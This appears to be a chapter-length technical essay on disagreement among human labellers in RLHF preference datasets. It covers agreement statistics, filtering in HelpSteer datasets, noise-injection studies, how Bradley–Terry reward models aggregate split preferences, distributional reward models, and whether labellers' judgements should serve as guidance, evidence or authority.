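Suppose one labeller gives four comparisons the labels +3, +1, −1 and −3, where a positive number favours the second output, and another gives them +3, −1, +1 and −3. The average squared difference is 2, and random pairing of the same labels would give 10, so weighted kappa is 0.8. The two labellers chose opposite outputs in half of the comparisons, even though many researchers would call a kappa of 0.8 strong agreement. Those disagreements matter as much as any others for a reward model trained only on which output won.

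Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of labellers, including those who judged only some of the items. The choice of statistic can noticeably change the result. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why labellers disagree. Three of the researchers independently assigned reasons to 50 disagreements from the MultiPref dataset, and their kappa was 0.59 and their alpha 0.68. Their kappa counted only identical sets of reasons as agreement, while their version of alpha gave partial credit when the sets overlapped.

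### Two explanations for 72.6%

InstructGPT's agreement rate fits at least two very different accounts of what labellers were doing.

In a one-answer world, every comparison has a right answer, and labellers make independent errors at the same rate. If each label is right with probability q, two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.726,

which gives q = 0.84. Each label is right about 84% of the time, and the majority of three labels is right q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 93% of the time. With five labels, the majority is right 97% of the time. A developer in this world can buy accuracy by buying more labels.

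If everyone agrees on 45% of comparisons and people divide evenly on the other 55%, two labellers will agree on all of the first group and half of the second, or 72.5% in total. More labels wouldn't settle the evenly divided comparisons. Three labels always produce a majority, but another three people would reverse it half the time.

Three labels per comparison can't tell these worlds apart. Three labels can only divide 3–0 or 2–1, and the agreement rate between pairs of labellers already determines how often each happens. All three labellers agree on 59% of comparisons in both worlds. Differences start to appear with four labels and are obvious with ten:

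| Labels per comparison | How they divide | One-answer world | Split world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4–0 | 49% | 52% |
| 4 | 3–1 | 40% | 27% |
| 4 | 2–2 | 11% | 21% |
| 10 | 10–0 or 9–1 | 49% | 46% |
| 10 | 8–2 or 7–3 | 44% | 18% |
| 10 | 6–4 or 5–5 | 7% | 36% |

Asking the same labellers to repeat comparisons helps show whether their disagreements reflect settled tastes. Labellers with settled but opposing tastes will repeat nearly all of their choices. Labellers who have no preference on the split comparisons and pick at random will repeat only about 73%, as will labellers in the one-answer world if they make a fresh error each time. A developer therefore needs both many labellers on some comparisons and repeated comparisons for some labellers.

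Real datasets probably mix these cases. Labellers can also split evenly even when one answer is right, for instance if only half of them spot a bug in a program. They can also share an error. If seven in ten believe that thorough reheating makes old rice safe, ten labels will tend to split 7–3 in favour of the dangerous answer, and a hundred labels will make that answer look even more certain. Only comparing the labels with carefully checked answers would reveal the mistake.

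### Why published figures are hard to compare

Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference has a weighted kappa of 0.890, which looks far better than 0.45 for InstructGPT. But Wang and colleagues calculated it after removing the labels that disagreed most. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe an earlier Nvidia dataset and report kappa at several stages, while Zhang and colleagues went back to its unfiltered labels:

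| Dataset | What the labels measure | Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness ratings | Initial collection | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness ratings | After better instructions, reviews and removal of outlying labels | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness ratings | After also dropping the most disputed samples | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2 | Preferences inferred from ratings | Unfiltered | 0.389 |
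| MultiPref | Stated preferences | Unfiltered | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Stated preferences | Three closest per sample, most disputed samples dropped | 0.890 |

Some of the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 may reflect real improvement, because the researchers worked with their vendor to clarify edge cases, such as how to judge helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. But they also collected up to five labels per sample and kept the three that agreed most, and the vendor removed labellers who often disagreed with the others. Together, the researchers and the vendor excluded about half of the labels.

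Filtering accounts for only part of the difference between 0.791 and 0.389. If one labeller rates two outputs 4 and 3, and another rates them 3 and 4, each rating differs by only one point, but the inferred preferences are opposite. MultiPref also differs because its four labellers per comparison could record a tie.

Suppose five labellers give a sample in HelpSteer3-Preference the labels +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3. The filter keeps the three closest labels, +2, +2 and +1. The sample stays because these differ by only one point, and the filter drops a sample only if they differ by more than two. Their average rounds to +2, meaning that the second output is "better". The average of all five labels is 0.2, which would have rounded to zero and kept the sample out of training. In this example, filtering raises the chance that two labellers picked at random chose the same output from 40% to 100%.

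The two-point limit can never remove a sample with five labels. Labellers couldn't choose zero, so at least three of the five labels must favour the same output, and labels that favour the same output differ by at most two points. Even if five labellers chose among the six options at random, the three closest labels, which the filter keeps, would have a weighted kappa of about 0.89.

The 0.890 figure is therefore poor evidence of how far Nvidia's labellers agreed, though this doesn't mean the labels are random. Some samples had only three or four labels, and the resulting reward models did well on tests they could not have passed by learning noise. Filtering may still make the data better for training. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that labellers can differ because of preference as well as misunderstanding, and chose their threshold as a compromise between keeping data and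 removing noise.

### When the same person judges twice

In most preference datasets, labellers almost never see an item twice, so there is little evidence on how consistently a labeller would judge the same item. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, where people scored models' replies in conversation, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

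They measured how similar the prompts were in meaning, much as Meta did to discard near copies, and found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores.

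| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (20%) | 240 of 673 (36%) |
| Median person's rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

One objection is that similar prompts may deserve different scores, and the paper's appendices largely support it. People in PRISM scored replies rather than prompts. Of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent, only 65 had the same prompt and the same reply, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. In the other 71 pairs, the person had scored different replies, so the differing scores are no sign of inconsistency.

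PluriHarms contained only seven distinct pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues thought people should rate the two prompts differently in four of them. One prompt, for example, asked how a school records its students' grades, while its partner asked about their personal details more generally. In the appendix, rating the worse prompt more than 15 points higher counts as consistent. The main text defines consistency differently, but the appendix's definition fits the average scores better. In about 106 of the 240 judgements (roughly 44%), the worse prompt was rated more than 15 points higher, yet the headline figure counts differences of this size as inconsistent.

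The remaining evidence is weaker but still worrying. On the three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request, 29% of judgements differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Among the 44 exact repeats in PRISM, scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. However, these repeats don't show how often scores are inconsistent, because the paper doesn't report how many exact repeats received similar scores. Earlier messages in the conversation could also explain some of the changes.

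Variation in a labeller's scores doesn't directly measure how often their rankings would change. If a labeller scores output A at 87 one day and 54 the next, and output B at 40 both days, A ranks first both times. Comparisons may therefore be more repeatable than scores, but that needs to be tested by having labellers repeat the same comparisons.

### The classifications that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistent raters affect the final labels, using a different measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by how much the same person's ratings varied across random sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that the ratings varied about as much within a theme as they did across random prompts.

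People with below-median ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and classified a prompt as harmful if the majority scored it above 50. When they drew panels only from people with low ratios, the classification flipped for 18.6% of prompts. (The appendix puts this at 17 prompts but gives no total.)

This shows that the choice of raters can change the labels a good deal, but not that filtering made them more accurate. A person who rates every prompt about self-harm at 95 has a lower ratio than one who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones. The filter may therefore have selected strict raters more than reliable ones, which would also explain why the selected raters gave higher scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. They found that raters' age, education,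 politics and other recorded traits barely predicted the ratio, so a developer couldn't use those traits to screen for it.

### Adding noise on purpose

Researchers can test how much unreliable labels matter by corrupting a known share of a dataset's labels and tuning a model on the result. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this with a 770-million-parameter model on summaries and conversations. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as correct, then made between 5% and 50% of them wrong. They tuned the smaller model with DPO and used the gold model to judge how often its outputs beat those of the SFT model.

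With fewer than 30% of labels wrong, each extra 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The tuned model still won more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, but with 50% wrong, tuning made it worse. At the same error rate, random flips, mistakes concentrated on close calls and errors in the scores did similar damage. A stronger penalty for diverging from the SFT model didn't generally help.

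The number of labels needed to detect a weak preference grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin by which right labels outnumber wrong ones, which may be why the damage accelerates. With 20% of labels flipped, the margin is 60 percentage points, and detection takes about three times as many labels as it would with clean ones. With 40% flipped, the margin is 20 points, and it takes 25 times as many.

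Other studies flip existing human or AI labels at random. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), a DPO model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 40%. The paper notes that the original labels already contained some noise, so "zero" means only that the researchers added none. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses the same design on two datasets.

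Gao and colleagues estimate that 20–40% of the preferences developers use are noise, and later papers repeat this range. But most of the figures behind it are rates at which reward models and AI judges differ from reference labels. Their figure for crowdworkers is 19–37%, and it counts any difference from the reference as noise. If every comparison has one right answer, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that 16% of labels are wrong, not 27%, and Gao and colleagues found fairly mild damage at that level. If labellers disagree because they are evenly split on some comparisons, more than half of the comparisons have no right answer, so their labels can't be wrong.

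This distinction affects methods that correct for noise. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, assume that every comparison has a right answer and that a share η of labels is flipped. They replace the ordinary loss with

loss = −log[(e^z + a)/(e^z + 1)], where a = η/(1 − η)

and z is the score of the preferred output minus that of the other. Flipped labels tend to collect among the comparisons that the model thinks are badly wrong, where the ordinary loss pushes hardest. If z is −4, it pushes with a strength of 0.98. With η set to 20%, the corrected loss pushes with a strength of only 0.05, so the model largely ignores that label.

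Wang and colleagues report better results than with earlier methods, and they prove that overestimating η does no harm under their assumptions. Ignoring careless clicks is sensible, but the method can also discard the real preferences of a minority who wanted a different kind of answer. Testing it with random flips would not reveal this problem, because researchers know that the labels they flipped are wrong. Random flips also differ from habits that labellers share, such as favouring confident answers, which can change the model's behaviour without lowering agreement.

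### What a dataset should publish

The most useful thing to publish is every individual label, with an anonymous labeller number, the order in which the outputs appeared and the version of the guidance. The public versions of HelpSteer2 and MultiPref previously contained only combined labels, and Zhang and colleagues could calculate unfiltered kappas only because the datasets' creators helped them release the individual ones.

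If the developer filters the labels, they should document how many labels and samples each step removed, and report agreement before and after filtering. In all cases, they should report raw agreement on which output was better alongside any kappa, and specify how the kappa was weighted.

A small part of the labelling budget should go on repeating items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, and in their example repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank careful labellers. If a labeller matches 80% of their earlier choices over 20 repeats, that figure has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. In a project like HelpSteer3-Preference, where most labellers judged too few samples to allow 15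 repeats each, the developer would have to pool the repeats and report one figure for the whole group.

The developer should also collect ten labels for each comparison in a random sample. A hundred comparisons would be enough to distinguish the two scenarios described above, since near-even splits would make up about 7% of them in one and 36% in the other. Experts should check the answers to some of these comparisons against sources to catch errors that most labellers share. For a dataset of full rankings, the developer should show some of the same outputs again as separate pairs and publish how often the choices form a cycle.

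## Deciding what to do when labellers disagree

Suppose a developer collects ten labels for a comparison, and six favour one output and four the other. More labels would measure the split more precisely, but the developer would still have to decide what to train on. The right choice depends partly on why the labellers disagreed, because a label from someone who missed an error should be treated differently from a label from someone who wanted a shorter answer.

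### Why labellers choose different outputs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined comparisons in which labellers chose opposite outputs and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because HelpSteer2's preferences come from separate ratings.

The researchers read samples of these comparisons and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. One comparison could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

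| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one output describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
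| Complexity | A more or less technical explanation of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Rejecting physical punishment for a pet, or listing acceptable kinds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Declining to work out a garbled sum, or attempting it | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Helping to design a game about overthrowing the US government, or declining | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | A gentle or a blunt reply to a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
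| Errors | Recommending the wrong algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste or unclear prompts, not from labellers' mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the prompts and outputs, without asking the labellers. Someone who chose the shorter answer about necklaces may have wanted brevity or disliked a claim in the longer one. The study may therefore have undercounted errors, especially since they are easy to miss.

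Earlier evidence showed that labellers slightly prefer longer outputs on average, but the results for length show that many people prefer shorter ones. A reward model that learns the average preference will therefore suit some users and annoy others.

Some labellers may have no real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers should establish whether a preference exists before working out how to combine it with others. If labellers chose between the two bean recipes more or less at random, a method that preserves their disagreement would be preserving noise. Repeating comparisons with the same people, as recommended in the previous section, helps to distinguish real preferences from random choices.

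### Differences between groups

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked for some conversations about their values and some about a controversial subject. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidance on what made a reply good.

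Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little variation. The importance of a model reflecting participants' values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. A developer can therefore expect broad support for accuracy as a criterion, but disagreement about whether a model should share its users' values.

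People from different backgrounds also tended to raise somewhat different topics, although every topic attracted a mixture of people. This makes the ratings harder to interpret, because a group that gives lower scores may have stricter tastes or may have asked questions that the models handled badly. The sample was more White, Western and educated than the world's population, and everyone in it spoke English.

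Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, reduced this problem by having 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses from a common pool. The responses were to prompts related to gender. Men rated them as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These figures come from a kind of regression that usually describes odds, so 18% probably means that men had lower odds of giving a higher toxicity rating, not that their scores were 18% lower.

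A developer can't tell from someone's group how that person will rate a response. Ali and colleagues found low agreement on toxicity even within each group they compared, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44.

### Differences between experts

Hiring specialists doesn't necessarily remove disagreement either. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 language model responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated the responses on eight criteria using detailed five-point scales. Even so, the researchers estimated that only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between responses. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about those on ADHD.

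In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. One looked first for anything that might hurt the user. Another cared most about whether the user would seek help, and saw a safe but cold response as a failure. The third emphasised cultural context and was strict about whether a response made its limits clear.

The psychiatrists' ratings differed most on those limits. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this criterion, and explained in the interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. When the first psychiatrist gave a response a 4, the third almost always gave it a 2, so averaging their ratings gives a 3, which represents neither view.

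Part of this disagreement would disappear if the psychiatrists ranked the responses instead of rating them. Someone who gives nearly everything a 2 has a stricter standard but hardly any preference between responses, so their ranking would mostly contain ties and would rarely contradict the first psychiatrist's. Strictness doesn't explain all of the disagreement, though. One psychiatrist's ratings of empathy and of clear limits were strongly correlated (0.90), while another's were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

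Jafari and colleagues also interpret the third psychiatrist's harm ratings, the highest of the three, as a sign of greater concern about harm. This interpretation is uncertain because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every criterion in one place and as the most harmful in another. The study shows that well-trained experts can hold incompatible standards, but it included too few psychiatrists to show how often they do.

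### When pooling reverses the majority

Training one reward model on all labellers' rankings combines their preferences in a particular way, whether or not the developer intended it. If 55% of labellers rank three outputs A > B > C and 45% rank them B > C > A, a majority prefers A to each of the others, so A would win a two-way vote against either.

If the developer trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on these rankings, the best fit puts B first with a score of 0.53, followed by A at 0 and C at −0.99.

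| Comparison | Labellers who chose the first output | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores, with one score per output, can reproduce all three percentages, because A would have to be only slightly better than both B and C while B was far better than C. Training instead finds scores that match each output's total win percentage. A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 55% with C, for a total of 110%, and the predicted 37% and 73% add up to the same total. B's total is 145% and C's is 45%. The output with the highest total gets the highest score, which here is B.

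This way of choosing a winner is called the Borda count, after a voting method that gives candidates points for their positions on each ballot. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by Borda count when the data combine people with different preferences. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons, equal sampling of every pair and a reward model that can give each output any score.

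B is a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last, while 45% of people rank A last. A developer might well choose it deliberately. But tuning doesn't make the model produce outputs in proportion to labellers' preferences. If the starting model is equally likely to produce each output and the penalty β is 0.1, the optimal policy produces B about 99.5% of the time.

The result also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If labellers had seen only A and B, A would have won by 55% to 45%. The choice of outputs to rank can therefore determine which of two answers a model learns to give.

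Uneven sampling has a similar effect. A full ranking of the three outputs supplies each pair once, so B comes first. If the developer collects separate comparisons and samples A against B more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, A comes first, even though the labellers' preferences are the same. In real data, the policy's more frequent outputs tend to appear in more comparisons, so the balance of comparisons can shift between rounds of tuning.

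Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that people can gain from misreporting their preferences. In this example, A comes first if about two thirds of its supporters pretend to prefer C to B. Paid labellers have little reason to do this, but members of the public who vote on a model's answers to political questions might have more.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay. A reward model trained on the users' choices gives higher scores to answers that leave the grants out, even though the information would matter a great deal to the minority and only slightly inconvenience everyone else. The researchers prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons can't reveal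 which output has the highest average value when people's preferences differ.

### What each response to disagreement keeps

A developer has at least seven ways to handle a split:

| Response | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the guidance and label again | One explicit standard | What people would have chosen without the new rule |
| Discard split comparisons | Clear preferences | Information about the prompts that divide people |
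| Take the majority | One label per comparison | The size of the minority |
| Train on every label | The minority's share of the training data | Who held each view |
| Predict a distribution of scores | A warning that people may differ | Who is likely to be on each side |
| Weight groups | A chosen balance between groups | Differences within each group |
| Fit separate models | A coherent set of preferences for each group | Data for each model, and a common standard |

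Rewriting the guidance works best when labellers have read the same rule differently. The developer could settle much of the psychiatrists' dispute about limits by deciding whether a response must say that it comes from an AI. That wouldn't settle their deeper dispute about whether a safe but cold response is a good one, which persisted despite the 90-minute practice session and detailed scales.

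Ali and colleagues tested several of the other options on the same ratings. They used DPO to tune seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, then had GPT-4o-mini score the models' outputs for toxicity. The table gives the average change in toxicity score from the untuned models, so a larger fall is better.

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
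| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority | −0.158 |
| Kept only the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal, but the methods also differed in how much data they kept. People disagreed on about 85% of the items, so requiring full agreement left only around 260 of 1,761, which alone may explain its poor result. Comparing averaging with majority voting is more informative because both give at most one label per item. But with about three people choosing among five options, some items may have had no majority.

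The test also measured only toxicity. A model can become less toxic without reflecting the views of outvoted labellers, so these results don't show that keeping every rating preserved those views.

### What a majority label hides

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that choosing one winner can conceal agreement as well as disagreement. They asked 20 people in Malaysia which of three responses to a prompt were acceptable, and let them accept any number. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority.

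Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each person had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support, so the 79% figure mostly shows that people found many responses acceptable. It doesn't show that different communities supported different responses, and the researchers assigned people to prompts at random, not by background.

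They also report that response A won on 57 prompts when they chose a single winner, although B received more acceptances overall. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so the tie-breaking method may have produced part of A's lead.

The point about forced choices still holds despite these problems. If labellers must pick one output, the data will always contain a winner, even when everyone would have been happy with either. One of the paper's examples is a question about Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A labeller in Sabah may have good reason to prefer the later date. A majority label would make one date look correct and the other wrong, when the best output would probably explain both.

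*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used a dataset of posts that people had classified as hateful, offensive or neither. A classifier trained on the majority labels was overconfident about contested posts on the boundary between hateful and offensive. The paper suggests that reward models may have the same problem, but only as a hypothesis, because it tested one small, older language model on one dataset.

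### What reward models do with a split

Zhang and colleagues tested reward models, including one trained to predict combined helpfulness ratings. That model's scores for two outputs differed by an average of 1.57 points when labellers agreed, 1.34 points when some labellers strongly preferred one output and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 points when most labellers saw no difference. The model had learned to recognise ties to some extent, but it scored outputs that divided labellers almost as far apart as those they agreed on.

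Training on every label instead of the majority label did not make a model better at recognising which comparisons would divide people. On MultiPref comparisons where labellers agreed, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave the preferred output an average probability of 79%, while a model trained on all the labels gave it 67%. The second model was also less confident about ties.

Even when a dataset records a split accurately, tuning can turn a narrow majority into near certainty, just as it can amplify a slight lean towards long answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of methods for combining preferences, discusses this as preference collapse.

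### Predicting how far people will differ

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each output instead of one. In the version that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, each output has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose A's mean is one point above B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of people will prefer A. If both are 2, it predicts 64%. The average difference in quality is the same, but in the second case people's opinions vary more.

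Comparisons alone can't determine the means and standard deviations. Doubling all of them leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a 64% preference could come from a small gap between means with little variation or a larger gap with more variation. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes adding rough labels, such as good, normal or bad, to fix the scale.

Zhang and colleagues took into account how strongly labellers preferred one output to the other. Their model predicts a tie if the two outputs' scores differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a strong preference if they differ by more. They trained it to match the proportion of labellers who gave each answer, and trained a separate model to predict what share of people would give each helpfulness rating from 1 to 5.

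AUROC measures how well each model identified divisive comparisons. It is the chance that the model will rate a randomly chosen comparison on which labellers disagreed as more divisive than a randomly chosen one on which they agreed, so guessing scores 0.5. Accuracy is how often the model gave the higher score to the output a labeller chose.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
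|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Distribution, trained on winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Distribution, trained on strength of preference | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each rating | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The researchers report an improvement of 0.16 in AUROC over standard reward models. On MultiPref, this is the gap between their Bradley–Terry model with majority labels and their best distributional model. Compared with Skywork, a larger existing reward model that scored 0.494, the gain is 0.12. Distributional training didn't lower accuracy when it used strength of preference. But a model with an AUROC of 0.648 still ranks an agreed comparison as more divided than a split one about 35% of the time. That may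 be good enough for choosing which comparisons to send to more labellers, but not for deciding automatically which ones have no right answer.

A developer can also use the predicted variation to make a model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher on 25.1% of these prompts. The figure was 13.4% for a distributional model that lowered the scores of outputs whose predicted scores varied widely. The distributional model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

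Here the variation came mostly from combining two instructions. When variation comes from people's tastes, the same caution could push the policy towards bland answers that nobody minds and away from answers that some people love.

### Weighting groups and fitting separate models

Weighting is useful when a group is too small to affect the result or when the labellers don't match the intended users. A developer might weight labellers to match the population, give each group equal influence, or protect whichever group a model serves worst. MaxMin-RLHF, which Xu, Santosh and Plank discuss in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, takes the last approach. In the example with three outputs, a rule that avoids anyone's last choice would select B.

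Protecting minority views may lower a model's score on an ordinary test. In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, a method that lets a developer choose which groups count and in what proportion. They reported that properly accounting for minority groups' labels reduced the performance of a classifier of toxic comments, which they saw as evidence that no classifier can satisfy everyone. The lower score may be more accurate, because a test based on majority labels counts every minority view as an error.

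Ali and colleagues trained separate models, each on an equal number of ratings from a different group. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points compared with training on men's.

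These differences show that whose ratings a developer uses can affect a model's behaviour, at least slightly, but they don't show that one group's ratings are better. GPT-4o-mini scored every model, so a model that matched Black participants' idea of emotional awareness would get a lower score if GPT-4o-mini scored that quality differently. Asking each group to judge the models would have tested whether people preferred the one trained on their own group's ratings.

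Fitting a separate model for every person is impractical because most people provide only a few comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes methods that instead learn a few common sets of preferences and estimate how much weight each person gives to each set. Another method fits a small group of reward models whose combined choices match the observed percentages. In the example with three outputs, a model that ranks A > B > C with a weight of 55% and another that ranks B > C > A with a weight of 45% would match these percentages exactly. The developer would still have to decide which model to use for a new user.

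### Three roles for labellers

None of these methods is right for every project, because developers ask labellers to do different jobs. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labellers. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts, including what a community believes. Or they can have the authority to decide how the model should behave.

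Take the comparison about disciplining a pet. Suppose seven labellers prefer the output that rejects physical punishment and three prefer the one that lists acceptable kinds:

| Labellers' role | What the split means | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Some labellers have misunderstood the policy | Ask the designers, correct the labels and clarify the guidance |
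| Evidence about whether punishment harms pets | Some labellers are probably wrong | Consult vets and research, and give informed labellers more weight |
| Evidence about what the community accepts | Opinion may be divided 70% to 30% | Check that the sample is representative and keep the percentages |
| Authority to decide | The panel has voted | Follow the agreed voting rule, even if the designers dislike the result |

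The designers can overrule all ten labellers under the first role, but they can't reasonably do so under the last, because there the panel's decision matters whether or not it is correct. Coyne argues that labellers gain this authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer has agreed to give it to them. Majority rule is a natural default but needs its own justification, especially if the same minority loses every vote.

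The labellers' role also affects which checks make sense. Comparing labels with the designers' own answers suits labellers who extend the designers' judgement. High agreement between labellers can be a good sign when a question has a factual answer. Neither check suits a survey of community opinion or a panel with authority, because the labellers may disagree for good reasons, and removing those who often dissent would bias the sample.

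Coyne places InstructGPT mainly in the first role, since Ouyang and colleagues said they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. He places Anthropic's early work in the second, because Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Giving crowdworkers that freedom could also fit the third role, so the classification depends partly on how one reads the researchers' explanation.

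Many instructions don't make the labeller's role clear. Under InstructGPT's guidance, labellers had to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but one person could have answered from company policy and another from personal conviction. Coyne suggests this confusion may partly explain low agreement. Researchers could easily test this by asking one group of labellers what the company's policy implies, another what most people would think, and a third what the model should be allowed to do.

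Mixing roles can also mislead the public. If a developer selects labellers who agree with its researchers, corrects them when they don't, and then says the public chose the model's values, it shifts responsibility onto people who never had the power to decide. Coyne recommends dividing labelling into separate questions and choosing a role for each.

### One common standard or several

The case for a common standard is strongest when people need to know in advance what a model will do. A model that refused a dangerous request 70% of the time because 70% of labellers wanted a refusal would reflect their opinions but give little protection, since a user could ask again until it complied. Separate models would have a similar weakness if users could switch to the most permissive one. Safety rules also have to protect people outside the conversation, who didn't choose the user's settings.

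A common standard is also easier to explain and correct. If a developer adopts one psychiatrist's approach to suicidal users, other psychiatrists can examine it and object. Averaging three psychiatrists' approaches may produce responses that none of the three would defend.

A developer that adopts a consistent rule may do worse on tests that reward different behaviour. Zhang and colleagues used one of their distributional models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, which uses a language model as the judge. For 21 of them, the likely source of disagreement was whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the response that complied. Responses that asked the user to clarify an unclear request lost in five cases out of six.

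The argument for pluralism is that some group has to set any common standard, and the model may serve people outside that group badly. A single standard also brings little benefit for many of the disagreements in Zhang and colleagues' samples. For example, giving every user an equally long answer about necklaces makes nobody safer. The developer could let users choose a length, or train the model to infer one from the conversation. For unclear tasks, the developer could reward the model for asking what the user meant or covering both readings.

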